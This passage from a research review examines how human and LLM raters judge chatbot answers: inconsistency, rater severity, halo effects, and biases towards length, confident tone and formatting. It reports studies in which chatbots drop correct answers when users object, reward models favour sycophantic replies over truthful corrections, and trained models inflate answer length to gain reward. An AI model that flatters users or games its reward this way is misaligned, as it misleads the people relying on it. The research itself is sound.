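The examples show that raters do sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, and they did not report how many identical repeats got similar scores. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. Each case is a pair of scores, so the one rater who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 could account for three of the 44.

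The classification depended heavily on the answer's topic. The researchers labelled a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain it, and they gave that label to all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk. But people using PRISM scored each answer alongside rival answers, which could change from one occasion to the next. A rater might reasonably have given the same plain greeting a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a broken one.

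The larger PRISM figures are harder to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater had given different scores to different answers, as raters are meant to.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, although the rate across all pairs was only 20%. The median probably comes from a larger set. In an appendix, the researchers count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 55% inconsistent. A few very consistent raters contributing most of the pairs could also explain the gap, but less simply. The reported average difference of 23.7 points seems to come from the larger set too. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by more than 60 on average to produce that figure,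 whereas the 44 identical cases differed by 35.

That larger set is unlikely to measure how often raters change their minds. Its rate of inconsistency stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If unstable raters were the cause, identical prompts should produce fewer large differences. The inconsistency more likely arises because the set pairs different answers to the same prompt, some of which were better than others.

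### The effect of wording on harm scores

PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers used an embedding model to find prompts with similar meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are. These measurements may not closely match people's judgements. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.42 between a different embedding model's similarity scores for 90 pairs of chatbot answers and people's ratings of how similar the answers were in meaning.

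The search produced only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, while in the other four one prompt was more harmful than the other. A rater who gave the two prompts in any of those four pairs different scores was therefore doing the job well. The headline total of 240 inconsistencies still includes about 106 cases in which, by the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher.

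The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
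| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the software and reactor prompts. On the software prompts their changes cancelled out, so a developer who averaged over many raters would get nearly the same result with either wording. On the reactor prompts most changes went in the same direction, so averaging would leave a 15-point gap between the wordings. The evidence for this framing effect comes from a single pair of prompts, though, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

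### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues divided PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and found that the less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. They report that keeping only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

In this analysis, the researchers also measured how consistently each rater scored prompts about the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A low ratio means that the rater gave similar scores throughout the theme.

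But prompts on one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. If one rater scores five prompts about violence 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another scores them 20, 50, 80, 60 and 90, the second looks inconsistent but may just be drawing finer distinctions. The scale also stops at 100, so raters who find nearly everything in a theme very harmful have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's usual variance corrects for some of this, but not for a rater who is strict about one theme and draws finer distinctions about another. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect how strict raters differ from those who draw distinctions, and we can't conclude from it that people who change their minds are more lenient.

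The figure for changed verdicts also has problems. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed 11, so some of the effect comes from using a smaller, different group of people. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

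Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether dropping or downweighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Developers could at least collect better evidence by repeating 5% of a rater's items, as the paper suggests, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In the paper's example of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, the repeats would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

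### Separating harsh raters from poor outputs

Some disagreement has a simple cause: one rater is stricter than another. Exam boards have dealt with this for decades, using statistical models that estimate a rater's severity and an essay's quality at the same time. These belong to a family called item response models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to the OpenAI summaries. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 5 and 6, the model says that

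ln(chance of the higher score / chance of the lower score) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how reluctant that rater is to move from the lower score to the higher one. Suppose θ − δ − τ is 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 then gives the higher of the two scores 88% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time. The summary is the same in both cases.

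The calculation requires raters to score some of the same outputs, because it estimates how strict each rater is by comparing their scores on those outputs. If one person scores only system A and another scores only system B, a lower score for B could mean that B is worse or that its rater is stricter.

Three of the 15 raters were mostly severe, and three were consistently lenient. Adjusting for this changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries. The two models with the highest raw averages had been trained on human-written summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of them and above the human-written summaries. An unusually strict rater who favoured the middle of the scale had scored one of the models trained with human feedback.

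Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the adjusted ranking needs confirmation. They could not estimate a single model covering all the sources of summaries, so they fitted the model separately for each source. Each fit has its own scale, and the comparison between sources depends on those scales being comparable. They also had no independent measure of quality to check the adjusted ranking against.

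Preference comparisons avoid the problem of severity, because a strict rater is equally strict with both answers and the effect cancels out. Severity matters for numerical scores, and for safety verdicts that depend on whether a score passes a threshold. Adjusting for severity doesn't help when raters want different things or understand "helpful" differently, because correcting for how strict each rater is can't remove those differences.

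### Pooling, weighting and discussion

Developers can also collect several judgements of each output and take a majority vote or an average. If raters are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%. Averages also become more reliable with more raters. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of (9 × 0.3) / (1 + 8 × 0.3), or 0.79.

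These gains depend on the mistakes being independent, so more raters would not close the gap between the two reactor prompts.

Weighting raters by consistency has a related weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's influence on the reward model by a consistency score. This would reduce the influence of a rater who answers at random, but one who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would get full weight.

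Discussion between raters may clear up a misunderstood question, but other raters can't use what they settle on unless someone writes it down. Nakamura and colleagues kept their three readers from discussing difficult cases because LLMs working from the same written instructions would not have had the benefit of those discussions. They rewrote the instructions instead. On one task, judging whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the readers' alpha on the same texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

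The readers had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so familiarity may explain part of that rise, but it can't explain why most of the recent LLMs also agreed more closely with the readers under the new instructions. Two of the smaller models did worse, apparently because the longer instructions were harder to follow. The improvement suggests that much of the original disagreement arose because the original question was vague. But clearer rules can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Nakamura and colleagues point out that keyword counts are easy to reproduce exactly but are usually a poor measure of the idea behind the keyword.

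### When an LLM judge agrees with the consensus

Developers often justify using an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues found this for all but the oldest of the 13 models they tested. On the seven tasks where the human readers agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged an alpha of 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Texts that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. When two readers gave the same label, the models matched the third reader 89% of the time on these tasks, compared with 66% when the two readers disagreed.

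This makes the LLMs reasonable substitutes for the three readers, who had no training in the tasks, but it doesn't show that either group was right. The researchers drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have made the wording easier for LLMs to apply.

Comparing a judge with a consensus can produce a much higher agreement figure. Suppose three people each give a yes-or-no verdict on 100 answers. They are unanimous on 60 and split two to one on the other 40, so two of them agree about 73% of the time on average. An LLM judge that matches the majority on 95 answers has 95% agreement with "human judgement", and looks far more reliable than the people it replaces. But the 95% figure does not reflect that one of the three raters disagreed with the majority on each of the 40 contested answers.

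Keough's study has a gap of this kind. The yes-or-no verdicts of his main judge, a version of Google's Gemini, matched the human consensus on 70 of 73 responses, for a kappa of 0.78, while pairs of human raters averaged 0.52. The judge and the panel agreed less about degree, and the judge's 1–5 sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23 with the panel's average scores. Keough concludes that the 0.78 is evidence only about the judge's verdicts, though most of his paper's findings concern its scores. Because the panel was small and not independent, he treats the human ratings only as a consistency check.

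LLM judges can also be consistent with themselves without agreeing with people. Tiwari had two small open models score each GPT-2 answer three times. They gave 97% and 92% of answers the same score all three times, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34. The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores, rating answers 23 points higher than people did on average.

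Using several different models as judges is a stronger check than asking one model repeatedly. Keough compared four judges and estimated that about half of the noise in their votes came from differences between the judges, which repeated votes from one model cannot reveal. But different models can agree and still use a scale badly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs rate social media comments for hate speech and fitted a Rasch model to the results. On whether a comment called for violence, the models had an alpha of 0.76, which many researchers would accept. Yet a stronger response on the five-option scale did not reliably require a more hateful comment. Human raters had the same trouble with a similar question about genocide, and the dataset's creators had already reduced that question's five options to two.

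## Controlled experiments: how the form of an answer changes its rating

Repeated ratings show how consistent a judgement is, but not what the rater is responding to. To find out, researchers change how an answer is written or presented, keep as much else the same as they can, and measure how the ratings change.

### What an overall score picks up

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first compared overall scores with specific faults. They collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked, yes or no, whether it contained each of ten errors:

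- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score when the others stayed the same. Refusals lowered it most, far more than factual errors and misrepresentations did. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so we can't conclude that raters don't mind them.

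The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters didn't care about them or didn't notice them. Nobody had told the people giving overall scores to check facts, but anyone can see a refusal at a glance. The regression also depended on the other group's marks, which were less reliable for factual errors (chance-corrected agreement of 0.64) than for refusals (0.94). Unreliable marks make an error's effect look smaller than it is.

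To check that raters were paying attention, the team sometimes replaced one of the two answers on screen with a "distractor", the same model's answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the distractor lower over 97% of the time and rightly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though an irrelevant answer can still be accurate and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

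Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of the whole answer, which influences how they judge each part. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It means scores on separate criteria are not independent. If a developer makes a model's answers more relevant, raters may report fewer factual errors even if the answers contain just as many.

### Assertive wording

For their second study, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts, using instructions that the raters could not see. One instruction told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and some texts had no extra instruction. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 texts themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. These are the results for factual errors, leaving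 out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Style the model was told to use | Texts raters marked as wrong | Texts the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported fewer factual errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more. Similarly, raters said that 8.5% of the cautious texts and 2.6% of the assertive ones misrepresented the request, while the researchers found that 14.6% and 19.3% did.

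The study divided 300 texts among five styles, or about 60 each, and the percentages in the table correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few texts, a difference this small could be chance. The study therefore gives weaker evidence that assertive answers contain more errors than it does that raters see fewer of the errors in them.

Individual raters may also have caught more errors than the table shows, because the raters' figures come from majority votes. If four raters each independently spotted 30% of the errors, and a tied vote counted as half an error spotted, the majority-vote figure would be only about 22%.

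The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so raters were not seeing the same claims in two tones. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

Across all the texts, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or whether good answers seem more assertive. The question may also have raised the correlation by asking how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, since people may call an answer persuasive because they think it is good. Comparing texts written under different instructions gives somewhat better evidence about cause. Assertive texts scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest, though the cautious ones also offered less information.

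All the models dated from 2023. One of them, Llama 2, was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than another model at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways.

### Hedged answers and long explanations

Trusting a confident answer can be sensible if the speaker is usually right when confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people use expressions of confidence in a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of Marvin's answers, such as "I think it's". The players relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening sounded certain and about 10% of the time when it sounded unsure. They relied on plain statements, such as "The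 answer is", about as often as on claims of certainty, at nearly 90% of the time.

Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on Marvin. When his confident answers were always right and his hedged ones always wrong, players made the right decision 97% of the time. That figure slightly overstates how well players did, because the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth to remove people who were not trying.

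For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the next 30 rounds, Marvin's wording again always showed whether its answer was correct, but players made the right decision only 86% of the time.

Hedging therefore helps people when it matches how likely the answer is to be right, but a reward model may still penalise it. Zhou and colleagues gave an openly available reward model questions about capital cities, with plain, confident or hedged phrases as the replies. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged phrases means raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. But in the comparisons used to train the reward model, raters chose hedged texts only slightly less often than plain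 ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied both the expressed confidence and the length of explanations. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o explained their answers to test questions. Each explanation included a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either long, short or limited to that statement. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, and the bare statements had about nine words. The 179 participants in these experiments estimated the probability that each answer was right.

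People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, regardless of how much confidence the answers expressed. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read long explanations would be more confident in the right one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the bare statements and 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% was too small to show that the longer explanations made judgements worse.

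These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and those answering trivia questions were not allowed to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to length when they have little other information to judge by. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

Other features could work as cues in the same way. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues as evidence that references to authority can sway both people and LLM judges. For formatting, records of real votes are weaker evidence than an experiment. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, describes how an earlier team adjusted a ranking for length and formatting. The ranking changed, but the team could not tell whether voters were biased towards style or whether the better-formatted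 answers really were better. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to show people the same answer with and without the formatting.

### Scores, choices and the order of answers

The format of the question can also affect a judgement. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of human judgement on the same 500 pairs of answers. One was a score from 1 to 7 for each answer, and the other was a direct comparison in which raters could call the two answers equal. When the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, the two methods gave different results for 59% of pairs.

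In most of these differences, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The methods favoured different answers in another 14%, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Ordinary disagreement between raters, rather than the format, could explain much of this inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one rater's choices matched the majority choice of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie. By that measure, agreement between raters was 62.7%. Scoring the comparison between the two methods in the same way gives 63.1%, so the two methods agreed about as well as different people using the same method.

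The researchers' explanation is also unclear. In their summary, they say that raters gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing answers directly. In an example they discuss, raters instead preferred the dense answer in the direct comparison but gave it a low score.

The format made a clearer difference when Bansal and colleagues evaluated two ways of improving a model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. People judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. When they compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When they scored answers individually, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for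 the one trained on scores. A developer using only direct comparisons would therefore conclude that training on comparisons works much better, while one using only scores would see almost no difference.

In a comparison, one answer also has to appear first or on the left. Researchers often randomise the order rather than measure its effect. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models make scientific claims sound more certain, randomised both the order of the items and which text appeared on the left.

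Suppose 80% of raters who judge the content prefer A to B, but one rater in five ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first. A gets 84% of the votes if it always comes first and 64% if it always comes second. If the order is random, A gets 74%, so the error no longer favours either answer, but the preference for A still looks weaker than it is.

### Labels naming a human or AI source

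Nahar and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the label saying who wrote it. In January 2026, they asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Four groups each saw a single label on every comment: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label.

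| Label | Average score of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. People who saw no label were about as strict as those who believed AI had written the comments. The two labels that credited a human made people more lenient towards bad arguments, and people who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the rest.

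Raters hired to judge chatbots usually know that they are reading AI outputs, so they may be more like the stricter groups. The larger risk is in comparisons between a model and a human writer, where raters who know which text a person wrote may overlook faults in it that they would notice in the model's text. Hiding the labels may not prevent this, because raters may still guess which text is the model's. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters listed features that made them suspect an LLM had helped write a scientific text, including bullet lists, punctuation and a narrow range of words.

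Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models' scores changed little across labels. But the models were no better than people at separating good arguments from bad. The gap between average scores for sound and fallacious comments was about 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude and 1.2 for Gemini, compared with about 1.4 for people who saw no label. The comments came from an existing dataset, so the study does not show how labels affect ratings of current chatbots' answers.

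### Why form affects judgement

The distractor test is the clearest evidence for a halo effect. The same model wrote both kinds of answer, so they should have been about equally easy to read and equally hard to check. They differed mainly in whether they fitted the prompt. Some raters may have counted an answer to the wrong question as factually wrong, but this would not explain why they also saw more self-contradictions in those answers.

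Hosking and colleagues' results offer little support for the idea that people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read. Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of texts in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, which is not a significant difference. The test was imperfect because the instruction for simple language told the model to write as if for a child, which may have put adults off. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, raters tended to prefer scientific texts that an LLM had reworded, mainly because they were clearer and more exciting. This preference doesn't show that people believe clear writing more readily.

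Checking facts also takes time, so raters may rely on tone or length instead. Hosking and colleagues asked the people marking errors to use Google or Wikipedia, and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. They report median pay of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, the rater had to read both answers and the prompt, which could include a whole news article, and check each answer for every kind of error. It isn't surprising that raters missed most of the factual errors.

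The effort of looking things up can't explain the effect of source labels, however, because people could find the fallacies just by reading the comment. The shorter completion times suggest that labelling a comment as human-written led people to read it less critically.

People can be confident in wrong judgements even when evidence is easier to find. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), some participants judged claims using retrieved passages or a model's explanation. When they were wrong, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.10).

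### What detailed rubrics repair

A rubric can make raters consider faults they would otherwise overlook when giving an overall score. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, the people who marked specific types of error in each text also gave it an overall score. For almost every type, their scores were more closely related to the errors than the scores of people who had not seen the list of error types.

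But raters can only account for errors they find. Raters missed most of the factual errors in the assertive texts even though they were told to look things up and given a checklist that asked about factual errors. The distractor test used such a checklist too, so marking errors separately doesn't prevent a halo effect.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of habits in chatbots' writing, recommends hiding the model's identity from raters where possible, which removes one cue that could influence their ratings. It also recommends scoring readability, relevance, faithfulness and support separately. Separate scores let a developer see when an answer is pleasant to read but poorly supported, provided someone has checked the support.

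Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds, clear guidelines and short tasks to reduce the mistakes raters make through confusion or tiredness. They also warn against trying to define a subjective idea completely. In one project they describe, researchers at UCLA developed detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed with each other, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would agree with.

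Another approach is to change the answers so that each explanation sounds as confident as the model is. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the probability the model gave its own answer. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A developer who wanted a model to hedge in this way would also have to keep later training from removing the hedges, because a reward model like the one Zhou and colleagues tested would give hedged answers lower scores.

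## Statistical studies of preference data: what preferred answers have in common

An experiment can test only a few features of an answer at a time, usually on texts written for the purpose. Developers also have large collections of choices that raters have already made between pairs of answers to all kinds of prompts. Researchers can search these collections for features that preferred answers share, although nobody controlled how the answers in each pair differed.

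### From choices to features

Researchers first draw up a list of features, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. For each pair, a program or a language model then records which answer has more of each feature: 1 if it is answer A, −1 if it is answer B and 0 if they are alike. Finally, a regression finds the weights that best predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …))

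where each f is the record for one feature and each w is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference between two scores. If politeness has a weight of 0.24, the more polite of two otherwise similar answers wins 56% of the time. If the same answer is also better organised, and that has a weight of 0.24 too, it wins 62% of the time.

A feature's weight in a regression depends on which other features are included. Longer answers are often more informative, so if the regression includes length but not informativeness, the weight on length reflects the effects of both. Adding informativeness to the regression, or "controlling for" it, means that the weight on length comes from comparing answers that are about equally informative.

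### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) first used three datasets to test the simple prediction that the longer answer is always preferred. They also trained a reward model on each dataset.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of its scores with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
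| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Only the WebGPT preferences come from raters, who leaned slightly towards longer answers. The reward model's scores followed length much more closely than the raters' choices did. This can happen when most of the reasons for a choice are hard to learn, because the reward model's predictions then depend largely on a weak but simple pattern. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this during training. The reward models stayed close to 50–50 on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

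Reinforcement learning on the WebGPT reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Between answers of similar length from before and after training, the reward model's score rose by only 2% of the overall gain. That figure is unreliable because few answers could be matched by length, but it was still only 15% in a version trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

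The researchers also trained a model with a reward that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. LLM judges simulating human raters preferred its answers to WebGPT questions over the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time. The researchers guess that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description to reach the target length.

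To remove the length bias, the team dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the new reward model no longer gave long answers higher scores, but its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, accuracy fell only to 61.9%, and a model trained on the new scores wrote shorter answers than one from standard training. The LLM judges preferred these shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the scores still correlated with length at 0.62. Balancing the data therefore worked well only on Stack, where the reward model could learn from features other than length.

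### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that the five chatbots they tested gave in to users easily. After a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To see whether raters' preferences might contribute to this, the team analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of preference comparisons published by Anthropic.

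GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features. A regression on these features correctly predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest features, each of which changed an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

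The team repeated the analysis many times, leaving out a sixth of the data or one of the features. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher.

This feature covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer that suggests lentil soup agrees with the user better than one that suggests steak, but it is also a better answer. The regression controlled for relevance, which may remove part of this problem. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) find sycophancy hard to separate from related concepts and note that the research does not evaluate how people perceive it.

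Sharma and colleagues also tested people directly, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. For each one, they had a model write two replies to a user who believed it. One reply explained the mistake, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The persuasive reply was the one a reward model rated best out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up.

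Crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when Claude 2 rated the misconception as more plausible. They were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the test measures how well people resist a persuasive argument for something false, not whether they reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply. But for the 33 misconceptions that Claude 2 found most plausible, it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Some of those 33 are arguably not misconceptions, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of their statements may be true. When the correction was only a remark like "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time. That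 result is weaker evidence of a bias towards sycophancy, because the sycophantic reply was a persuasive paragraph and so was also longer and more detailed than the remark.

Next, the team instructed a model to defend misconceptions, generated 4,096 replies to each one, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. For the most plausible misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. A judge that picked a truthful reply whenever one existed would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply above every truthful one available.

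Optimising for the reward model did not always increase sycophancy. Two of the three measured kinds became less common when the reward model selected from up to 32 ordinary answers, but two became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 open models at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model. This is consistent with raters' preferences contributing to the behaviour, but it does not show that they cause it, because post-training also includes learning to imitate example answers.

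### Features found by a program

When researchers write the list of features themselves, they can only find preferences they have thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find the features instead. For each pair of answers, an embedding model turned both answers into lists of numbers, and the program subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe these differences using 32 recurring patterns, with about four per pair. A language model described each pattern in words, based on five pairs that showed it strongly, and another model checked the description on 300 more pairs.

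They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They then used a regression that controlled for length to estimate how much each feature mattered. For each feature, the table shows the difference between an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and when it has less.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
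|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

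The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset also wrote down why they chose an answer. An LLM judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen absent features.

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the strongest refusals. Usually one model had refused a toxic request, while the other had often complied, and most voters chose the other model's answer. Reversing the votes on up to 1,000 such pairs before training a reward model raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, with no measurable loss on other tests. Only the votes had changed, so the original votes must have caused much of the original reward model's poor result.

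Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, went back to a fixed list of traits. Their software grew out of *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a method that has language models derive readable principles from preference data. A language model marks which answer shows more of each trait, and the software calculates how strongly raters favour it:

strength = κ × share of pairs in which the trait differs

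Here κ is the kappa statistic for agreement between the raters' choices and the trait. Suppose one answer is clearly better formatted in 60% of pairs, and raters choose it in 64% of those pairs. Then κ is (0.64 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.28, and the strength is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.17.

In 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16. Factual correctness (as judged by the language model) had a strength of 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Acknowledging uncertainty and refusing to answer were both at −0.05.

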